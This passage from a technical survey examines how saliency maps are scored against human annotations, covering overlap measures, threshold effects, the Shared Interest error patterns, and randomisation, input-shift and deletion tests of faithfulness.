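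The identity holds for single inputs but not for averages. For the network ResNet-101 with XRAI maps, Morrison and colleagues report an average GTC of 0.253 and an average saliency coverage of 0.435. Applying the identity to these averages gives an IoU of 0.190, but the actual average is 0.197.

Now take an object of 100 pixels and a single saliency map, and apply three thresholds to it:

| Threshold | Pixels in S | Overlap with G | GTC | Saliency coverage | IoU |
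|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 200 | 95 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Medium | 80 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Strict | 30 | 28 | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.27 |

The model, the prediction and the map are the same in every row. But an analyst using the loose threshold would conclude that the model relied on the object and its surroundings, while the strict threshold would make it seem that the model relied on a small part of the object and almost nothing else.

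### What moves the scores besides the model

Boggust and colleagues tried nine thresholds based on saliency scores on photographs of vehicles. They note that stricter thresholds raise saliency coverage and lower the other two measures, assuming that the true features are also the most salient. If the highest saliency scores lie on the background, a stricter threshold can lower all three measures. IoU can also rise before it falls, as it does in the table.

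Thresholds that fix the size of S also limit the possible scores. If S is the top 5% of pixels and the object fills half of the photograph, GTC and IoU cannot exceed 0.1, however good the map is. When objects vary a lot in size, Boggust and colleagues therefore prefer thresholds based on the saliency values or the model's behaviour. Giving S the same size as G avoids the limit, but then the two coverages have the same denominator and are always equal, so an analyst cannot find cases where one is high and the other low.

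Scores also depend on the saliency method. Boggust and colleagues found that methods with smooth, continuous regions, such as Grad-CAM, often score higher than methods with sparse maps, such as plain gradients. This is partly because a sparse map covers less of an object's area, even when it points to the same object as a smooth map. If a sparse map marks every fourth pixel of an object and nothing else, its saliency coverage is 1, but its GTC and IoU are only 0.25. A smooth map that fills the same object scores 1 on all three measures. Boggust and colleagues conclude that scores are comparable only within one saliency method and one threshold. The cutoffs for calling a score "high" or "low" are also specific to that method and threshold, and an analyst should choose them from the distribution of scores.

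The saliency coverage of a random S equals, on average, the share of the input that G occupies. A saliency coverage of 0.6 is therefore well above chance for a bird in a wide sky, but no better than chance for a truck that fills 60% of the frame.

### Agreement between people and models on text

The chance level changes how to interpret the results of *A Comparative Study on Textual Saliency of Styles* (de Langis and Kang, 2022), which compared readers' eye movements with words that annotators had highlighted and with integrated gradients from BERT, a transformer trained on text. The study tracked the eye movements of 20 people reading 90 short texts that were polite, impolite, positive or negative. Occasionally a text had an unexpected style, such as a rude post in a block of polite ones, to draw the readers' eyes to the words that carried the style.

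The IoU between eye tracking and either of the other two was between 0.26 and 0.31, and the IoU for all three together was 0.05 to 0.06. These values are no evidence of agreement, because unrelated scores would give similar or higher ones. De Langis and Kang cut each set of scores at its median, so about half of the text counted as salient in each. Two unrelated halves share a quarter of the text on average and together cover three quarters, which gives an IoU of 0.33. For three unrelated halves, the IoU is 0.14. If tied scores left each set at 40% of the text, the chance level for two sets would still be 0.25. Most of the correlations between the underlying scores were also near 0. De Langis and Kang nonetheless see some overlap, and suggest that eye tracking could be a bridge between human and machine perspectives.

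The differences between annotators and readers make sense. In "Thank you for your kind comment", the annotators highlighted "thank you", while the readers looked longer at "your kind comment". It is not obvious which should be G.

Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations*, found more agreement on a different task. People searched a paragraph for the answer to a question, and G was the answer itself, on average 2.6 of 97 tokens in the English texts. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen word inside G scores higher than a randomly chosen word outside it. It needs no threshold, and chance is 50%. Gaze scored between 59% and 73%. Saliency maps from layer-wise relevance propagation scored from about 67% to 96% across four transformers, so the maps usually matched the annotation better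 than gaze did.

That is less surprising than it sounds, because Brandl and colleagues left out the questions that a model answered badly, and a model that finds the answer can be expected to rely on those words. Webcams also record gaze less precisely than laboratory equipment.

### Averaging over thresholds

In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) argues that comparisons at a single threshold are unreliable and proposes using many. The procedure scales each map from 0 to 1, computes IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and takes the area under the resulting curve. Aksoy applied it to seven saliency methods, using ResNet-18 and 500 photographs of skin lesions. The table shows the mean scores for five of the methods.

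| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7, so the choice of threshold can decide which method comes out best. For integrated gradients, the percentage gap between the area and the single-threshold IoU changes by more than 200 percentage points with the threshold. Aksoy's headline claim is that the threshold can alter rankings by this much, but integrated gradients ranks last at all three thresholds.

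Aksoy attributes LIME's constant IoU to its use of superpixels. But LIME normally gives different superpixels different scores, which would make IoU vary with the threshold. We would expect a constant IoU if the maps contained only two values, in which case the set S had been chosen before the test began.

Averaging reduces the influence of any one threshold, but the result still depends on how a method scales its scores. For example, taking the square root of every score in a scaled map keeps the pixels in the same order but lifts more of them above each threshold, which changes the area. ROC-AUC would stay the same because it depends only on the order.

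The results also depend on the mix of lesion sizes in the images. Grad-CAM's area rose from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones, and most of the other methods also did better on large lesions. Aksoy notes that the results come from one dataset and a two-class task, and may not carry over to others.

### The pointing game and the share of importance

The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, does without S altogether. It takes the single highest-scoring point in a map for a given class and counts a hit if the point lies on any annotated object of that class. The accuracy for each class is

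hits / (hits + misses)

and the final score is the average over classes.

Always pointing at the centre of the image does well because photographers tend to put objects there. This baseline scored 69.5% on VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs, and 27.7% on COCO, whose photographs are often more crowded. With the image network VGG16, plain gradients scored 76.0% and 37.1%. On VOC07, that is only 6.5 percentage points better than the baseline, which ignores the network. Zhang and colleagues also report results for a harder subset, where the objects of the class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object is present. On the VOC07 part of this subset, the centre baseline scored 42.6% and gradients scored 56.8%.

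The pointing game always tests the map for a class that is present in the image, whether or not the network predicts that class, so a high score doesn't show what led to a wrong prediction. A miss is also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues count a map for "sink" that peaks on the faucet and a map for "skis" that peaks on the ski poles as failures, but the network may have relied on the faucet, as with the snowmobile and the helmet. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) therefore pairs the pointing game with a separate test of whether a map finds the regions that matter for the classifier's output. A map that passes that test but fails the pointing game can show that a classifier works well in a counterintuitive way.

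A single point is also not much evidence. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) uses a stricter version that counts every point above a threshold as a hit or a miss. The share of hits is the saliency coverage, but the analyst again has to choose a threshold.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Score-CAM*, avoid the threshold by weighting each pixel by its score. If eᵢ is the score of pixel i, their version of the game measures

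Σ eᵢ over pixels in G / Σ eᵢ over all pixels

which is the share of total importance inside G. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call this relevance mass accuracy. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) reports the share outside G instead, as a false positive rate.

If every score is either 0 or 1, the share of importance inside G equals saliency coverage. Like saliency coverage, this share is 1 for a map that highlights only a dog's ear. Arras and colleagues consider this an advantage over IoU, which favours maps that fill the whole object even if the classifier needs only part of it. They also propose relevance rank accuracy, the share of the |G| highest-scoring pixels that lie in G. They say neither measure requires a map to match the object's boundaries, but a rank accuracy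 of 1 requires the top |G| pixels to fill G exactly. Rank accuracy equals either coverage measure when S is the same size as G.

The result also depends on how negative scores are handled. Suppose the positive scores add up to 6 inside G and 2 outside, and the negative scores, all outside, add up to −4. The formula gives 6/4, or 150%. Setting negative scores to zero gives 75%, and taking absolute values gives 50%. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* takes absolute values, then smooths each map to reduce the penalty for scores just outside G and caps the highest 1% of values. Each of these steps can change the result, even though the measure has no threshold.

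### One score for a model and a method together

Researchers often rank saliency methods by overlap score, assuming that a better method puts more of its importance on the object. Arras and colleagues point out that this requires the classifier to base its decision on the object alone, which nobody can guarantee for real photographs. A map can also easily get a perfect score without using any information about the model. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* constructs a reference map by setting every score outside G to zero, which makes its false positive rate 0.

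Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, kept the saliency method fixed and changed the model. They trained a network to detect diseases in chest X-rays. They then trained one copy further to produce Grad-CAM maps inside the areas radiologists outlined, and another to produce maps outside them. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the three networks distinguished affected from unaffected X-rays almost equally well, with ROC-AUCs of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.83. Their hit rates, measured with a version of the pointing game, were 0.11 for the original, 0.58 for the copy trained to point inside and 0.03 for the copy trained to point outside.

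All three cases used the same saliency method, Grad-CAM, so a low hit rate does not by itself show that a saliency method is bad. Even a high hit rate is not enough to show that the network relies on the diseased area, because the extra training directly rewarded the network for which areas its maps highlighted.

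## Eight recurring patterns of agreement and error

The coverage scores describe how S and G overlap, regardless of whether the prediction was right. In *Shared Interest*, Boggust and colleagues sort predictions by both their scores and their correctness, and name eight patterns. Two of these correspond to the surprising cases. The confuser pattern covers wrong predictions where S closely matches G, and the sufficient context pattern covers right predictions where S barely overlaps G.

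### How Boggust and colleagues found the patterns

Boggust and colleagues first used the method to rank images by how well the salient region matched the labelled object, in a tool they demonstrated in 2020. Their 2021 workshop paper already names eight patterns.

Boggust and colleagues identified the patterns by reading through examples, not by a statistical procedure. They computed the scores for several models, sorted the predictions by score and described what they saw. They repeated this on more datasets and models, adjusting the definitions and checking that the same patterns appeared. The image models were convolutional networks, and the text models were recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The paper does not report whether a second group of people sorting the same predictions would have found the same eight patterns.

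The published examples come from two setups. For images, Boggust and colleagues used ResNet50 and LIME on ImageNet photographs of dogs and vehicles.

For text, they used beer reviews and a recurrent network that predicts the aroma score, and they took S from integrated gradients. Aroma scores run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, each worth half a star. A prediction counts as right if it is within 0.05 of the reviewer's score.

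### The rules and examples

| Pattern | Prediction | Rule | Image example | Text example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | A trailer truck, with almost its whole rectangle salient | Almost every word about the aroma is salient, and the prediction is 0.9 |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High saliency coverage, low GTC | A tractor, with only a tyre salient | Four of 29 annotated words, such as "chocolate" and "vanilla", give a strongly positive prediction |
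| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | A snowmobile, with a helmet salient | "Zilch", written about the taste, gives a negative prediction |
| Context dependent | Right | High GTC, low saliency coverage | A streetcar, with the streetcar and its tracks salient | "Rich" and "smells" are salient along with the context words "nutty", "cocoa" and "almond" |
| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | A moped, called a "motor scooter" | Almost every word about the aroma is salient, but the prediction is 0.9 and the reviewer gave 0.6 |
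| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High saliency coverage, low GTC | Two dogs in a shopping cart, called a "whippet" from the dogs' faces | "Vague" and "odor", from a sentence of 12 words, give 0.3 instead of 0.6 |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | A moped, called a "church" from the church behind it | "Metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome", from elsewhere in the review, give 0.4 instead of 0.7 |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low saliency coverage | A trailer truck, called a "harvester" from the truck and the field around it | The aroma sentence and nearby words such as "impressive" give 0.9 instead of 0.6 |

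All four wrong text predictions miss by 0.3, or one and a half stars, so none of them is a borderline error.

In the table, S can nearly match G, lie inside it, surround it or lie mostly elsewhere. Each of these four relations appears once with right predictions and once with wrong ones. The snowmobile and the moped in front of the church, for example, follow the same coverage rule and differ only in whether the prediction matches the label.

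These four relations can hold between any two sets, so anyone who sorts predictions by coverage will get similar groups. Boggust and colleagues could discover only whether predictions fall into each group in practice, and what those predictions look like.

The names can also mislead. "Sufficient" implies that sufficiency was tested, but for the photographs S is LIME's top five superpixels, and Boggust and colleagues do not report whether ResNet50 would still predict "tractor" with only the tyre visible. In the beer reviews, the threshold is model-based, so S is sufficient by construction, and "zilch" alone is enough for the negative prediction. "Vague" and "odor" are likewise enough for the prediction of 0.3. That example is called an insufficient subset, but the two words are insufficient only for the right answer.

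### What each pattern leaves open

A pattern narrows down what may have happened, but every one of the eight is compatible with at least two explanations.

**S matches G.** Boggust and colleagues regard human-aligned predictions as the ideal. The network may be using the whole truck, as a person would. It may instead rely on a small mark on the side of the trailer. LIME scores whole superpixels, so it would then highlight the entire patch that contains the mark.

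When the prediction is wrong, the label may be incorrect, as with the moped, or the network may be unable to distinguish two similar classes. Another photograph, labeled "snowplow", shows a truck clearing snow, and the network predicts "pickup". In the beer review, the annotated sentence is positive, so a person might also have guessed a score above 0.6.

**S lies inside G.** In a sufficient subset, the annotation may include more than anyone needs to make the right prediction, as the aroma sentences do. Or the network may rely on too little, which works for this input but might fail for others. The scores do not distinguish these two cases. For example, ResNet50 recognises a Maltese dog from its head in one photograph and a tractor from its tyre in another, and most people would worry only about the tractor prediction.

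An insufficient subset may mean that the network put too much weight on a few features. For example, it calls an English setter a "Dalmatian", and S contains the black and white spots on the dog's face. The shopping cart error is different, since the dogs' faces belong to G only because the rectangle around the cart encloses them. If annotators had traced the cart's outline, S would probably have fallen outside G and the same prediction would have been a distractor.

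**S lies mostly outside G.** When the prediction is right, the network may be relying on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not what makes it true. Boggust and colleagues suspect this of "zilch" because reviewers who dislike a beer's taste tend to dislike its aroma too, so the network may have learned to use either. Or the annotation may be too narrow. In a photograph of a horse cart, G contains the cart and S contains the horse, which is surely part of what makes it a horse cart. Neither explanation establishes that the network could do without the true features, because establishing that requires removing them.

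A distractor may mean that the network named another object in the picture, such as the church. This counts as an error because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, even when it shows several objects. The network may also have drawn a false conclusion from the background, as when S contains the snow and the network calls a Samoyed, a white dog, an "arctic fox". In the text example, the network may be responding to the general mood of the review instead of the words about aroma.

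**S surrounds G.** A person might also reasonably use the tracks to identify a streetcar, or the surrounding street to identify a taxi, so a context-dependent prediction may be harmless. But it may also depend on a correlation that will not hold elsewhere. In text, it again matters which words are annotated, since "nutty", "cocoa" and "almond" can all describe a smell. A loose threshold can also add background to S that contributes little to the prediction.

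In context confusion, the context may have caused the wrong prediction. In one photograph, a man sits at a desk with a Chihuahua in his lap, and ResNet50 predicts "laptop", with the dog, the desk and the keyboard all salient. But S also includes the true features, which could have caused the error by themselves. The network might classify the trailer truck as a harvester even in a car park. The coverage scores cannot distinguish between these two explanations, but masking the field and running the network again would help.

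### Where the rules overlap

Taken literally, the rule for sufficient context does not pick out the cases its name describes. Suppose G has 100 pixels and the prediction is right, and compare three possible sets S:

| S | Pixels shared with G | GTC | Saliency coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels, all inside G | 10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 pixels, containing all of G | 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
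| 120 pixels, mostly outside G | 20 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

All three rows have an IoU of 0.1, so they all satisfy the rule for sufficient context. But in the top row every salient pixel lies on the object, so it also satisfies the rule for sufficient subset. In the middle row the whole object is salient, so it also satisfies the rule for context dependent. If the saliency method is faithful, the model uses the true features in both of these rows. Only the bottom row resembles the snowmobile recognised from a helmet.

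IoU cannot exceed either coverage score, so if the same cutoff defines "low" for all three scores, every sufficient subset and every context-dependent prediction has a low IoU. The literal rule for sufficient context then includes every case of both patterns. Among wrong predictions, the rule for distractors likewise includes every insufficient subset and every case of context confusion.

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan acknowledge part of the problem in *Explanation Alignment*. They note that IoU penalises a model for relying on only part of an object, so they also report the pointing game.

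Requiring all three scores to be low repairs the rule. With a cutoff of 0.3, the top row drops out because its saliency coverage is 1, and the middle row drops out because its GTC is 1. The bottom row stays. In fact it is enough to check the two coverages. If neither exceeds 0.3, the identity that links the three scores gives

IoU ≤ 1 / (1/0.3 + 1/0.3 − 1) ≈ 0.18

so IoU is low as well. The same repair works for distractors.

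The overlap is smaller when the cutoffs differ. Boggust and colleagues built interactive tools for browsing predictions, and the filters shown there suggest the cutoffs they had in mind. For photographs of skin lesions, the filter for sufficient context is an IoU between 0 and 0.1. For beer reviews, the filter for sufficient subset is a saliency coverage of at least 0.7 and a GTC of at most 0.3. If an analyst applied both filters to the same data, right predictions with a saliency coverage of at least 0.7 and a GTC of 0.1 or less would appear in both lists. The review with four salient words out of 29 has a GTC of 0.14, so if all its salient words lie inside G, it would fall just outside the sufficient context filter.

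The case is also unambiguous when S and G share nothing, because all three scores are then 0. All ten lesion photographs that Boggust and colleagues display as sufficient context score 0 on all three. The literal rule works for these clear examples but causes problems when someone uses it to sort a whole dataset.

The rules can also leave a prediction unclassified. When both coverages are 0.8, S and G mostly coincide, but IoU is only 0.67. If "high" means at least 0.7, the prediction fits none of the eight patterns. The published rules can thus put a prediction into two categories or into none, although MIT News describes the technique as sorting each decision into one of eight.

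A simple alternative would be to drop IoU and use one cutoff to label each of the two coverages high or low. The four possible combinations, together with whether the prediction is right, would place every prediction in exactly one of the eight patterns. However, two nearly identical predictions could land in different patterns if their coverages fell on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### What counts as high or low

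Boggust and colleagues give no general values for "high" and "low", only the advice to take the cutoffs from the distribution of scores.

Results from Morrison and colleagues illustrate why a universal value would not work. For a Swin Transformer tested on the same 100 photographs, the mean IoU was 0.079 with XRAI and 0.264 with Grad-CAM. An IoU of 0.17 would be about twice the average for XRAI but well below the average for Grad-CAM.

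A score can also be low when the model relies on the true features. Bang and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with a square of random colour in the corner of each image. The colour carried no information about the digit, and the network reached 98% accuracy, so it must have used the digit. Yet the mean IoU between the digit and the network's plain-gradient maps was only 0.294, which would count as low with a cutoff of 0.3.

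Choosing cutoffs from the distribution avoids this problem but changes what the patterns mean. If "high" is the top quarter of IoU scores, then a quarter of any model's predictions have a high IoU. A human-aligned prediction is then one with a higher IoU than most others from the same model. An analyst could use such cutoffs to find photographs worth looking at, but not to conclude that one model is human aligned more often than another.

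The threshold that produces S can also move a prediction from one pattern to another. Consider again the object of 100 pixels from the comparison of loose, medium and strict thresholds. Suppose the prediction is right, and use the simple version of the rules with a cutoff of 0.5:

| Threshold | GTC | Saliency coverage | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.95 | 0.48 | Context dependent |
| Medium | 0.60 | 0.75 | Human aligned |
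| Strict | 0.28 | 0.93 | Sufficient subset |

The same prediction and saliency map can therefore fit three of the four patterns for right predictions, depending on the threshold. If the prediction were wrong, it would count as context confusion, a confuser or an insufficient subset at the same thresholds.

### The evidence that the patterns recur

Boggust and colleagues conclude that the patterns occur regardless of the saliency method. Besides the examples in the table, they support this with a grid of 48 examples from vehicle photographs, one for each pairing of the eight patterns with six gradient-based methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP and Grad-CAM. Every map explains the predicted class, and S contains the pixels that score more than one standard deviation above the mean.

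The grid does establish that each combination of scores and correctness can be found with each method. That is a fairly weak result, because maps that had nothing to do with the model would produce many of the same combinations. For a random S, the average GTC equals the share of the image that S occupies, just as the average saliency coverage equals the share that G occupies. This gives the following patterns:

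| Share of image in G | Share of image in S | Average GTC | Average saliency coverage | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.1 | Sufficient context or distractor |
| 80% | 10% | 0.1 | 0.8 | Sufficient subset or insufficient subset |
| 10% | 80% | 0.8 | 0.1 | Context dependent or context confusion |
| 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 | Human aligned or confuser |

So maps of pure noise could fill all eight columns, given objects of different sizes and a suitable threshold. The grid's threshold makes this harder, since at most half of an image's pixels can lie more than one standard deviation above the mean, and scattered noise would then rarely match a whole object. But some maps, such as those from Grad-CAM, consist of a few large patches, and in a large enough set of photographs a randomly placed patch will sometimes land on the object. Because the grid shows only one selected example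 per cell, the matches in it could be due to chance.

A stronger test would count how often each pattern occurs and compare the counts with those from random maps of the same size and shape. The paper reports neither the counts nor the comparison. It plots the distribution of each coverage score on the vehicle photographs, for seven saliency methods and nine thresholds, but it plots each score separately. Counting sufficient subsets, for example, requires knowing how many correct predictions have both high saliency coverage and low GTC. We also cannot tell from the published results what share of errors are confusers.

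Later work with the same scores still does not show how common each pattern is, because it reports averages. Morrison and colleagues give average scores for four networks, and Bang and colleagues average IoU over whole datasets in a study of 195 ImageNet models. A mean IoU of 0.2 could come from a model that scores 0.2 on every photograph, or from one that scores 0.8 on a quarter of them and 0 on the rest.

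## Tests that change the model or the input

A pattern label such as "human aligned" or "confuser" describes the network's behavior only if the saliency map shows what the network used. If S matches G because the method outlines whatever object is in the picture, the label describes the picture, and the network could have used anything. Nobody knows the real reasons for most predictions, except in networks trained to rely on a planted feature. But a saliency map should meet some requirements whatever the reasons are. For example, it should change when someone destroys what the network has learned.

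### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this requirement into two tests. In the weight test, the experimenter

1. computes a map for the trained network,
2. replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and computes the map again,
3. continues down through the layers until no trained weights remain, and
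4. compares each new map with the original.

In the label test, the experimenter trains one network on images with their true labels and a second on the same images with the labels shuffled. The shuffled labels have nothing to do with the images, so the second network can only memorise them. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to over 95% accuracy on the training images, but the networks did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared the saliency maps from the two networks for the same images.

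The tests used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. One measure of similarity was rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Another was SSIM, which compares the local structure of two images.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
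|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Signs change, but the object stays visible | Signs change, but the object stays visible |

Integrated gradients gives a score of 0 to any pixel that equals its baseline value, which explains the last row. With a black baseline and a white digit on a black background, every background pixel scores 0, whatever the weights are. If G is the digit and S is every pixel with a nonzero score, saliency coverage is therefore 1 even for a network with random weights. The sizes and signs of the scores inside the digit depend on the weights, but this choice of S ignores both.

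Adebayo and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, point out that edges attract human attention, so such maps tend to look right to people even if they reveal nothing about the network.

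The grid of 48 examples in *Shared Interest* includes a column for guided backpropagation. A close match with G in that column is weak evidence about ResNet50, because an untrained network might have produced much the same map.

### Is the randomisation test sound?

Critics accept that a map should depend on the model, but dispute that a map must be bad if it stays similar after randomisation.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute the similarity between trained and untrained networks' maps to the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. An untrained network may also respond to the digit because nothing else is there. The two maps would then match even if the saliency method were perfect.

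Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the maps for a trained and an untrained network should differ. In one, they joined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both halves for the untrained one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer plain gradients.

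Their examples show that guided backpropagation can pick up what a network has learned, but they don't validate overlap scores on ordinary photographs of one centred object. A map that would look the same for an untrained network is not evidence of what the trained one learned, whether the fault lies with the method or the photographs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures similarity. For two patches A and B, SSIM contains the factor

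(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If one map is random noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the factor. A noisy map therefore gets an excellent score in the test without containing any information. Plain gradients of deep networks are noisy, so part of their good result may come from the noise.

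Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a smooth lake surface, randomising the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should still give the lake a low score. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a random layer, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their formula, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most about 3%. In networks like ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around the randomised layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated, so the maps should be similar too.

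Randomising one layer alone can give a very different result from randomising every layer from the top down to it. In *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, a 2025 paper on maps built from random masks, randomising only the fourth layer gave a map with a rank correlation of 0.92 with the original, while randomising every layer from the top down to the fourth gave a correlation of 0.02.

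Binder and colleagues looked for these problems because two kinds of test gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation. But when they replaced the highest-scoring patches of photographs with blurred copies and measured the drop in the network's output, it clearly beat plain gradients and integrated gradients. This second result supports guided backpropagation less than it seems to, because objects usually matter to image networks, and so a method that outlined objects without using the network could also do well at finding patches that matter. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomisation as a yes-or-no test, without ranking the methods that pass.

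Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing. This made gradient-based methods look worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the network VGG-16. The other version drops similarity altogether. It measures the complexity ξ of a map by the entropy of its scores, which is high when they are spread evenly over many values, and computes

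(ξ after full randomisation − ξ before) / ξ before

A larger rise counts as better. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the original order. But a map of random scores did not always come last, which is a problem for a test of faithfulness. Hedström and colleagues also scored the reliability of the tests, with 1 as perfect. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the entropy version between 0.55 and 0.74, depending on the task and the methods compared. The maps from all ten saliency methods, including guided backpropagation, changed at least somewhat under randomisation, so all ten methods passed the yes-or-no version.

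Researchers still use the test, as in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which keeps it as a complementary check while acknowledging its shortcomings. The choice of similarity measure also remains a problem, as results from *qZACH-ViT* (2026) illustrate. The table compares maps before and after full randomisation of a transformer, averaged over 28 cases.

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% |
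|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Grad-CAM for tokens | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The RISE maps hardly changed by cosine similarity, which compares the raw scores. They are unrelated to the originals by the other two measures, since two random rankings would share about 10% of their top tenth. A large component common to all RISE scores, the average output over the masks, probably inflates the cosine. *qZACH-ViT* calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on every measure, but the overlap it reports is lower for RISE. Overlap is the relevant measure for an analyst who takes S from the top 5% or 10% of scores.

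### Shifting the input without changing the function

The opposite requirement is that a map should stay the same when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, call this input invariance and test it with a constant shift. They add the same vector m to every input and adjust the bias b of each unit in the first layer, whose weights are w, to cancel it:

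x₂ = x₁ + m

b₂ = b₁ − wᵀm

Then wᵀx₂ + b₂ = wᵀx₁ + b₁, so every later layer receives the same values. The two networks therefore have the same outputs and gradients. In the main experiment, one network took handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1 as input, and the other took the same digits with values from −1 to 0.

Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks. Gradient × input did not, because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients gave different maps with an all-zero baseline but identical maps with a black image baseline. SmoothGrad gave identical maps if the method it smoothed did, and different maps otherwise.

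The function min(1, x1 + x2) shows how large the effect can be. Subtracting 1 from both features changes the function to min(1, u1 + u2 + 2) and moves the input from (1, 1) to (0, 0). Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline gave each feature 0.5 before the shift. The input now equals the baseline, so each feature scores 0, although the output is still 1.

Kindermans and colleagues could also choose a shift that produced a misleading map. When they added a checkerboard to every image, a checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps, even with the black baseline.

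We can read this as a warning about baselines more than a refutation of integrated gradients. In the digit experiment, zero means black in one network and white in the other, so one map compares the digit with a black image and the other compares it with a white one. If the analyst adds m to the baseline as well, x − x′ stays the same and so does every score. This is easy when the analyst knows the shift, but they may not know it if the network's preprocessing is undocumented. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies the same idea to the weights, changing them without changing the function and checking whether conclusions drawn from gradients still hold.

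A method can pass both the randomisation and shift tests and still give uninformative overlap scores. For example, if the reference map that sets every score outside G to zero starts from plain gradients, it changes when the weights change and is unaffected by a constant shift. But its saliency coverage is always 1, even if the network relied entirely on the background.

### Deletion and insertion

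Removal tests are more relevant to overlap with G, because they check whether the features a map ranks highest affect the output. *RISE* (2018) introduced two widely used versions. Deletion masks pixels from most to least important and plots the class probability after each step. A good map should produce a sharp drop, and so a small area under the curve. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a good map should produce a fast rise.

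Deletion tests whether the top features are needed, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. Whichever feature is deleted first, the output during deletion is 1, 1 and 0 for min(1, x1 + x2), and 1, 0 and 0 for x1 × x2. The areas under these curves are 0.75 and 0.25, and no ranking could lower either one. A poor deletion score may therefore mean that the model has redundant evidence, and scores are comparable only for the same model and inputs.

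The two tests can also favour different methods. In the insertion results of *Look at the Variance!* (2021) on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, RISE scored between 0.44 and 0.55, while Occlusion scored between 0.12 and 0.15 and fell below a random ranking in three of four comparisons. Occlusion measures the effect of removing one patch from a complete photograph, which reveals little about how to build up a prediction from a blank image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) finds that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharper ones on deletion. It prefers deletion because the early images in that test stay close to the original.

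If masking a set S of pixels inside G makes the probability drop sharply, we have evidence that true features drive this prediction. The pixels of G outside S might still be unneeded. The probability might also have dropped because the network was not trained on photographs with holes in them.

### Retraining after removal

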